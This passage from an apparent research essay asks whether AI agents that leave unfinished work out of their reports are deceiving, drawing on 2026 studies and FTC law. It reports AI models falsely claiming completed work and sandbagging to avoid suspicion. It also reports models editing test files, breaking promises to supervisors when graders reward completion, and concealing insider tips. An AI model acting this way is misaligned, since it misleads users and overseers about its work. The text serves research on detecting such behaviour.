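Tarsney's definition is the only one in the table that doesn't rely on purpose and has a clear test. Researchers can compare what people believe before reading a statement, after reading it, and after seeing all the relevant information. Tarsney estimates that doing this by hand would take thousands of hours for a single model. Work reports should take less time to test because the log records what the agent opened. Tarsney also proposes "defensive systems", separate AI systems that add context to misleading output. One could compare the list with the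 log and attach a note about the six files.

Berger (2026) objects in *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* that behavioural definitions group simple, less dangerous cases with strategic deception and offer little guidance about what to look for inside a model. Shkolnikov likewise considers Park and colleagues' definition useful for classifying risks but too coarse for explaining behaviour. A model that repeats a common misconception and a poker program that bluffs because bluffing wins may both cause false beliefs, but for different reasons.

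Berger's alternative requires states that guide behaviour as beliefs and desires do, including one that works like a desire for the other party to believe something false. The standard for having such states is low, since even a thermostat can have very limited ones, but this definition still attributes a purpose to the model. Tarsney can reply that an effects-based definition is meant to support strict standards for AI output, and that a manager needs protection from a misleading list whatever produced it. That is a good reason to use the effects-based definition in safety rules, but it doesn't settle the dispute about purpose.

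### The purposes of raters and developers

In *ChatGPT Isn’t ‘Hallucinating.’ It’s Bullshitting* (Undark, 2023), the biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu argue that bullshit requires intent, but that it need not be the AI's. They say algorithms bullshit when their creators design them to impress or persuade people without taking care to maximise truth.

Whether this gives the agent's silence a purpose depends on what the people involved knew and wanted. Raters who mistook the silent report for a complete one did not want to mislead anybody. Developers who never compared the reports with the logs may have wanted thorough work, without knowing that silent reports scored higher. If nobody else was involved, no one intended the manager to believe that the agent had checked all 40 contracts.

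These developers could still fit Bergstrom and Ogbunu's description, because they wanted impressive reports and took too little care over accuracy. But wanting to impress people is different from wanting to mislead them, so the description supports a charge of carelessness without showing that the omission's purpose was to create a false belief.

Suppose the developers run a test and learn that silent reports score 0.8 and honest ones 0.5, but that silent reports score only 0.3 when raters have the log. They keep the old reward anyway. If they keep it because retraining is expensive, they foresee and tolerate the manager's mistake as a side effect. But the mistake is part of their plan if they keep the reward because customers who think their jobs are complete renew their subscriptions. The silence then has the purpose of misleading, as a loaded die has the purpose of cheating, because the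 developers kept it for that effect.

A list that the agent wrote before the developers' decision could lack a purpose that an identical list written afterwards has, even if the agent's weights did not change. Emails and meeting notes would therefore be better evidence about this kind of purpose than experiments on the model. Published research makes it difficult for developers in late 2026 to say they had no warning about penalties for hedging, but it does not show they knew their own graders penalised notes about unfinished work.

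Users can also supply a purpose. If the manager reads the log, learns about the six contracts and forwards the clean list to reassure a client, she deliberately misleads the client. Shkolnikov makes the same point about fraud, arguing that the deceptive objective belongs to the person using the model unless the model selects misleading output for its effect.

Developers' purposes do not always explain what a model does. Meta built CICERO to play the board game *Diplomacy* and wanted it to be largely honest and helpful to other players. According to Park and colleagues, Meta trained it on a "truthful" subset of its data and taught it to send messages that matched its planned moves. Yet in one game, playing as France, CICERO agreed with Germany to move against England in the North Sea, then promised England protection there. Once England was convinced, CICERO told Germany. If a model's behavior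 could get its purpose only from developers' intentions, this deception would have no purpose, even though it helped CICERO win.

Tarsney gives a related reason not to substitute people's intentions for a model's. A political campaign might send voters thousands of messages written by a language model, some of them misleading, without anyone on its staff knowing what they say. The contract agent's omission is similar if its raters were fooled and its developers were unaware. In that case, these people made mistakes, but none of them wanted the manager to be wrong.

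### Liability without proof of intent

Hicks, Humphries and Slater worry that attributing agency to AI programs shifts blame away from programmers and users. Yet companies can be responsible for misleading people even if nobody intended to. The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, uses a standard that does not require proof of intent.

The FTC's *Policy Statement on Deception* (1983) begins with "a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead the consumer". Its examples include failing to perform promised services. The FTC's *Enforcement Policy Statement on Deceptively Formatted Advertisements* (2015) restates the full test. The consumers must be acting reasonably under the circumstances, and the misleading point must be material, meaning likely to affect what they do or decide about a product. The FTC considers the "net impression" an advertisement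 gives, including its format, and any information needed to correct that impression must be prominent and unambiguous.

Under this test, statements that are each true can be deceptive together. The FTC's staff told search engines in 2002 that consumers expect results ranked by relevance. A search engine therefore deceives its users if it does not clearly disclose that advertisers paid for positions in its results, even if every link works. In another case, the FTC challenged advertisements made to look like news reports, although some carried the word "Advertorial" in small print. By the same reasoning, a note about six unread contracts at the bottom of a long appendix might not correct the impression given by a tidy list on the first page.

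Suppose a company advertises that its agent checks every contract in a folder, but doesn't tell customers that the agent often skips some without saying so. If this is likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that matters to their purchase, the advertising meets the FTC's test for deception. The test does not include intent, so it makes no difference whether the company's raters were fooled or its developers knew. Intent can still come up as evidence. In a case about mortgage advertisements that sounded like government announcements, a court observed that the defendants had intended people to associate them with the federal government.

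It is less clear whether the agent's own list would count as a statement by the company, because the 2015 policy covers only commercial speech that the FTC can regulate. The advertisement is therefore easier to challenge.

The law can also treat false statements and misleading impressions separately. In *Truth and Deception*, Bertomeu and Cheynel (2026) note that consumer protection laws recognise misleading omissions and selective emphasis even when no statement is false. In their economic model, a sender faces one penalty for departing from the literal truth and another for leaving the receiver with inaccurate beliefs. Raising the first penalty reduces exaggeration but makes messages less informative, because senders stick to imperfect standard wording. Raising the second makes messages more informative but leaves more exaggeration, which receivers can predict and discount. A penalty for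 false statements alone would not affect an agent that hands in 34 true ticks.

An omission can also have a purpose without creating liability. Suppose the developers train the agent to hide the order in which it opens files, because they want customers to think it works through each folder systematically. The omission has a purpose, and it misleads people. But if no customer's decisions would depend on the order, the omission is not material, and the company has not deceived anyone under the FTC's test.

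## Tests of whether a model's omissions follow a goal or a habit

Experiments can help show whether the contract agent had a reason of its own for leaving out the six contracts. If the omission serves a goal, it should change once it stops serving that goal, but if it is a habit, it should stay much the same. Work from 2026 includes several such comparisons, though mostly of broken promises, false answers and writing style rather than omissions.

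### What a ready admission shows

*Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, from April 2026, contains the closest observations to the contract case. Greenblatt asked Claude Opus 4.5 to convert a program to run asynchronously, so that it could start one operation while waiting for another. The model wrote asynchronous versions of most functions, but the program went on using the old ones. The existing tests passed because the code they tested hadn't changed. In its report, the model called this an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked how the program now worked, the model still didn't mention that the program wasn't using the new functions. When he asked whether it had actually done the conversion, it said it hadn't.

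On another occasion, a model ran a script to set up new machines. The script printed errors, but the model reported that the job was done. When Greenblatt found that the machines didn't work and asked about it, the model turned out to know about the failure.

These admissions show only that the model could access the information. In a guessing game, Shkolnikov told two open models to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Their later answers about which option they had chosen were spread across all ten, because nothing in the conversation had fixed a choice. When the prompt named the secret choice, both models recovered it in all 160 cases. A model can evidently look up what is in its context when someone asks. The contract agent's log is in its context, so the agent might count the unopened files for the first time when the manager asks about them.

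In one of Greenblatt's examples, a model built a set of questions that should each have taken several steps of reasoning, but the questions gave away one of the intermediate answers. The model presented a neatly formatted sample without comment when asked to show some of the data, but identified the flaw immediately when asked whether there were any issues. It is unclear whether the model had known about the flaw all along or first properly checked the data when asked about issues.

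The admissions count against the idea that the model is determined to hide the gap from its user, since such a model would have reason to deny it. But a model could aim to make a good first impression and also have learned to answer direct questions honestly. The model's response also seems to depend on who raises the gap. According to Greenblatt, Opus responded readily if a human user even hinted that something was missing. If an AI reviewer pointed out the same gap, Opus often replied that it was a documented limitation, work for later, or impossible to fix under time constraints that did not exist.

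Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking". The model seeks to appear successful across many kinds of task, possibly at the expense of other objectives. He suspects a mix of drives is behind it more than a single aim, and he blames poor grading of work that is hard to check. He does not think the models are deliberately sabotaging anything.

This evidence comes mainly from Greenblatt's own use of two models and from what others told him. He often gives models very hard tasks and leaves them to run unattended, and he expects that this makes the behaviour more common and easier to notice than it is for most people. He gives no omission rate that could be compared with anyone else's. But Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of a newer model, also includes a case in which the model said it had tested work end to end when it had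 not.

### Reflexes and pursuits

A trained behaviour is a reflex if it stays the same when the model's evidence changes, and a pursuit if it changes in whatever way still serves some goal. Suppose that every machine used in training had the same security hole, and a model learned the command that exploits it. A model with a reflex would keep typing that command on machines without the hole, while a model pursuing a way out would try something else when the command failed.

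For the contract agent, the test could be a message from the manager saying that she compares every list with the log and that a clean list from an unfinished job annoys her. If the job is unfinished, a clean list can no longer fool or please her. An agent that was pursuing either result has a reason to change its report, while an agent acting from habit will tick the same items as before.

By this test, many of the omissions that Greenblatt describes look like habits. Opus often ignored his instructions to work thoroughly and overcome its bias towards stopping early, and it kept giving him polished reports even though they did not satisfy him. A model that wanted to satisfy its user would have had a reason to stop writing such reports. So would a model that only wanted a careless judge to think the user was satisfied, because even a careless judge could see the complaints in the conversation.

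Training could easily produce a habit. If a grader rewarded tick marks and confident summaries on every task, a model could score well without ever estimating what a particular reader would believe. Because the same ticked list would always work, nothing in training would teach the model to adapt it to the reader. The habit could then persist even with readers whom such a list makes more likely to doubt that the work is complete.

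Some of what Greenblatt saw doesn't fit this description well. When he made the model follow a checklist before finishing, it went through only part of the list. When he added a program that let it finish only after it had output a statement that the task was thoroughly complete, it sometimes output the statement falsely. When he gave it a budget, it used the budget as an excuse to stop. He had to keep closing loopholes, and a model that keeps finding new ones is behaving more like something pursuing a goal than something with a fixed habit.

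But the goal that best explains these episodes is finishing early, and the false statement let the model stop whether or not anyone believed it. Greenblatt suspects that training rewarded early finishes, for instance by penalising length or by failing runs that used up the context window (the amount of text a model can process at once). Opus 4.5 often finished just before its window was full. An agent could therefore be resourceful in skipping the last six contracts and still write its closing list out of habit.

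Omissions that stay the same whatever the user says may still serve a goal, because the model may be writing for a grader it has learned to expect rather than for the user. If the imagined grader checks only for features such as tick marks, the same list satisfies it every time, and pursuing the goal looks just like a reflex. Telling the two apart requires changing what the model believes the grader checks for.

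The boundary between a goal and a habit is also blurred. A habit can depend on many features of a situation, and more varied training probably increases their number. An agent with separate habits for human questions, AI reviewers and budgets would seem flexible to anyone who observed it in all three situations. The distinction is clearest at the extremes, so a researcher may have to describe how much a behaviour adapts, and to what.

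A model could omit things by reflex in ordinary use and still pursue high scores on tasks that resemble its training exercises, with a clear goal, a fixed end and a grade. Strong evidence of pursuit on those tasks would therefore not rule out reflexes elsewhere. A different explanation is that models behave worse the longer they run without a human checking on them. Greenblatt's tasks were long, difficult and unattended, so his experience can't separate these explanations. An experimenter could separate them by giving a model the same contract job with and without a visible score, and with and without a manager who looks in every hour.

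### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed models' beliefs about what graders reward and measured whether the models' behaviour changed to match. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on what it believes the grader rewards. Such a model is hard to recognise when the grader rewards what the developers want, because it then behaves just like a model trying to do what the developers want. The researchers therefore created conflicts between the grader's rewards and the developers' intentions.

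They could have stated the grader's preference in the prompt, but models may recognise this as a test. One model reasoned that it should side with users because graders would reward that. The researchers taught the models through training instead:

1. They described a world in which the grader prefers one thing, such as a certain style of code, and another party prefers the opposite. The other party was the users, OpenAI's leadership or, as a control, EU law.
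2. For each party's preference, a language model wrote about 4,600 documents, including memos, news articles and academic papers. The documents covered what each party wanted but never showed an AI model acting on it, since the model in training might simply have copied that.
3. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and another copy on documents with the two preferences swapped.
4. They gave both copies the same tasks and compared what they did.

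If R is the rate at which a model does f, the result is

R(grader wants f, other party wants the opposite) − R(grader wants the opposite, other party wants f)

A positive number means the model sides with the grader. An earlier version of the method, which changed one party's preference at a time, failed because the models generalised from one party to another. The researchers had trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership. When it learned from the documents that EU law required a style of code, it inferred that the leadership must support EU law and adopted the style.

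To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained three versions of an open model to please the grader, the users or the leadership, and then tried to identify which was which. This mostly worked, but the version meant to please users sided slightly with the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. The researchers think they trained this version less successfully than the others.

They then turned to OpenAI's reasoning model o3, using checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) from a run that aimed only at capabilities and included no safety training. The new documents described agents that could not finish a task without breaking a rule. In one set, the grader rewarded agents that finished anyway and hid what they had done, while OpenAI's leadership demanded honesty. The other set reversed this. In the test that followed, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain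 file-editing tool, and then had to choose between keeping the promise and completing a coding task. It broke the promise at these rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards completion roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68.

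The late checkpoint broke promises about as often before it saw the documents about completion as it did afterwards, so those documents did not teach it to do so. Learning that the grader rewards honesty did change its behaviour. Both sets of documents greatly reduced how often the early checkpoint broke promises. Højmark and colleagues suspect that reading so much text about honesty made both copies more careful about promises, regardless of which grader preference it described. The differences between the rates are therefore more informative than the individual rates.

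The pattern recurred in a second test, where the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified figures in a regulatory report. The researchers also tracked coding style, which has no moral significance, across four checkpoints and 14 sets of tasks. The models increasingly sided with the grader against every other party. In conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and EU law, their behaviour changed comparatively little.

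Rewarding a narrow trick can produce something broader than a habit, but how much broader varies greatly. Redwood Research had trained two models on programming tasks that rewarded any solution that passed the tests, and both learned to edit the test files. Højmark and colleagues then applied their method to both models. The one based on the open model gpt-oss-120b had also become much more responsive to the grader's taste in code, although the documents never mentioned test files. Its average difference in favour of the grader was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original model. In the other model, Kimi K2.5, the difference rose only from 2 points to 15.

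The o3 results come from one training run and mostly short tasks. The method also works only if the documents change just the intended beliefs, which the researchers did not check broadly. Still, the late checkpoint's promise-breaking is hard to explain as a reflex, because the same starting model did the opposite on the same task when it had different beliefs about the grader.

When a model promises not to use a tool and then uses it without saying so, the supervisor ends up with a false belief. Højmark and colleagues never varied what the supervisor could find out, so their results don't show whether the model was aiming at that belief. It may have used the tool only because the tool finishes the task. If the model broke its promise just as often with a supervisor who was watching every tool call, the false belief would be a side effect. If it kept its promise only when watched, the supervisor's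 ignorance would be part of the explanation.

The same method could test the contract agent. One copy would read that graders reward clean lists while the developers want every gap stated, and another would read the reverse. If only the second copy added notes about unread contracts, the agent's silence would depend on what it thought earned reward. Testing the represented-aim account would still require comparing how the agent reports to managers who know about the six contracts and to managers who don't.

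A case that Højmark and colleagues take from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos Preview comes closer to what that account requires. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers to its task, then deliberately handed in a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A habit of looking successful would have led it to hand in the perfect score. Its stated reason concerns what a checker would conclude, and handing in a worse solution fits that reason. This is one episode, and a model's written reasoning does not always match what produced its action, but it looks more like an attempt to create a false impression than anything else in this body of work.

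### Changing what the reader knows

Shkolnikov directly varied what the reader knew. He had two open models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, play an automated trader called Alpha. Alpha has traded on a colleague's tip about a merger that had not been publicly announced. The manager, Amy, then asks whether Alpha received non-public information before trading. In one version, she knows only what Alpha reports about the trade, while in the other she has already seen the colleague's message. Alpha's answer doesn't affect the money in either version.

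Shkolnikov compared the probabilities each model gave to the true and false answers before it selected one, rather than counting the answers it selected. This avoids mistaking a false answer selected by chance for a preference. In a separate test with questions about an equipment log, about one answer in five was false when the selection method left the false answer available. Some answers were false even though the model had given the truth a higher probability.

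The models leaned more towards concealment when Amy did not already know. The table gives the increase in percentage points:

| Wording of the question | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" is the truthful answer | 59 | 25 |
| "No" is the truthful answer | 8 | 1 |
| Average | 33 | 13 |

A model that conceals in order to mislead should behave roughly like this, because hiding something from a person who already knows it is useless. Ward and colleagues' definition of intention calls for a similar comparison, in which the false belief becomes impossible. But the effect nearly disappears in one wording, and for Qwen it is only one point.

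The prompts may explain part of the difference. The version in which Amy knows also states that someone told Alpha about the merger before it was public, which may have made the models more inclined to say "yes". That would reduce concealment when "yes" is the truth and increase it when "no" is, which is the direction of the difference in the table. Averaging the two wordings would roughly cancel this bias, so the 33 and 13 points might reflect more than a leaning towards "yes". Even so, they don't show that the models were thinking about what Amy would come to believe.

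In a follow-up experiment, Shkolnikov varied whether Amy had no record, a partial record or a complete record of the trade's origin, and whether she would read the report at all. He also asked the models how much the report could change her conclusions. The first run failed its checks on whether the models had understood the situation. In the revised version, the models did not treat the partial record as a distinct case, and the results did not establish that a change in Amy's beliefs explained the link between her knowledge and the models' answers.

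Other results look more like association than pursuit of a goal. When Shkolnikov gave Alpha the objective of maximising returns, Gemma leaned 12 points further towards concealment if concealing the tip preserved the profit, and 3 points further if concealing it lost the profit. For Qwen, the increases were 9 and 4. If the models were pursuing profit, the instruction should have made them more honest when concealment lost the profit. Perhaps the instruction evoked a familiar character, the ruthless trader who hides his sources, and the models wrote what such a character would say. The smaller increases when concealment lost the profit suggest that the payoff also had some influence, but the models did not reliably understand the payoff rules, so Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory.

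In another exploratory test, he told the models that Alpha's gains were fictional and that the experiment would score their own performance separately. The score shifted Gemma's answers by about 6 points and Qwen's by about 11, while Alpha's gains shifted them by about 1 and 3. These effects are small, but they are consistent with the o3 results, where the model also gave weight to whatever it took to be its own grade.

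The models also concealed much less when they had only a motive than when they also had a strategy. Shkolnikov gave them the goal of protecting the gains and told them that admitting the tip would forfeit those gains. Adding an explicit strategy, to present the trade as the result of public analysis, increased concealment by a further 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. The contract agent's prompt contains no such strategy. If the agent has one, it probably learned it in training, and an agent can carry out a learned strategy without working out again why it works.

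Saying "no" to Amy is a false statement, whereas the contract agent only leaves something out. An experiment adapted to omissions would give the agent its log, tell it either that the manager has a copy or that she doesn't, and measure the probability that it ends the list with a note about the six contracts. The instructions about the manager would have to mention the log equally often in both conditions, so that neither reminded the agent more strongly of the gap.

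### Grader awareness inside a model

Two models can write the same words for different reasons, so researchers also examine internal activity. A probe is a simple test that reads a particular kind of information from that activity. In steering, researchers strengthen or weaken a pattern in the activity while the model works, to see whether its behaviour changes.

Anthropic used probes and steering on the model behind Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights but different safeguards. According to a summary by Højmark and colleagues, probes showed that the model represented environments differently depending on how easy they were to cheat. This difference grew during training, as did unspoken reasoning about graders. Steering against the representation of the grader changed the model's behaviour and lowered its training reward. Anthropic reports that the changes included how the model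 communicated in coding environments.

This experiment is relevant to closing lists because it connects how a model writes to an internal representation of being graded. If weakening the representation changes the writing, the representation helped produce it. The model's transcripts could not have shown this. Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic's monitoring of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model had mentioned grading.

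A habit could still depend on such a representation. The model's sense of being graded might trigger the same confident style every time, so weakening the representation would change the style even if the model never considered what this grader wanted. To show that the model is pursuing a goal, researchers would have to change the preference it attributes to the grader and find that its writing changes to match, as coding style did in the experiments with synthetic documents.

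Anthropic also found that grader awareness is lower in deployment settings than in training, which suggests a way to test whether hiding gaps continues as a habit after the agent stops pursuing its original goal. Researchers could measure grader awareness while the contract agent writes lists in training and for real customers. If awareness fell sharply but the agent hid its gaps just as often, the hiding would no longer depend on the agent's sense of being graded. If the agent disclosed more gaps as awareness fell, grader awareness would be a plausible cause of the hiding, and steering could confirm it.

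Anthropic says that Mythos 5 sometimes takes reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analysis of its internal activity indicates it is aware at the time that these actions are transgressive. The equivalent for an omission would be a pattern of internal activity that represents the six unread contracts while the agent is writing its list. If researchers strengthened this pattern and the agent then added a note about the contracts, inattention would explain the omission better than an intention to hide it. An intention to hide it would require a second pattern that represents the manager's belief, and altering that pattern would have to change whether the agent mentioned the contracts.

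### Separate reasons for the gap and the silence

An agent may also have one reason for leaving a gap and another for not mentioning it. Suppose the contract agent reads 34 contracts, then skips the last six because it has begun to doubt that the review is ethical. It then hands in its usual clean list.

The agent's doubt explains why it did less work, but not why it didn't say so. It might have left this out so that the manager wouldn't notice and correct it, or it might have written the same list it writes after any job. A tester could help separate these explanations by telling the agent that the manager already knows about its doubts and seeing whether it then reports the six contracts.

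The table compares the published results on the three requirements of the represented-aim account.

| Source | The gap | The reader's belief | The reason for silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt | The model can report it when asked, but may not have noticed it earlier | The reports continue with a user they do not please | Probably habit, alongside a drive to finish early |
| Højmark and colleagues | The test involves a broken promise, not unfinished work | The supervisor's knowledge stays the same throughout | The late o3 checkpoint does what it believes the grader rewards |
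| Shkolnikov | The prompt states the hidden fact | Concealment increases when the manager does not know, by 1 to 59 points | Unclear, since the follow-up did not identify her belief as the link |
| Anthropic | The steering targets grader awareness, not knowledge of a gap | No evidence either way | A representation of being graded affects how the model writes |
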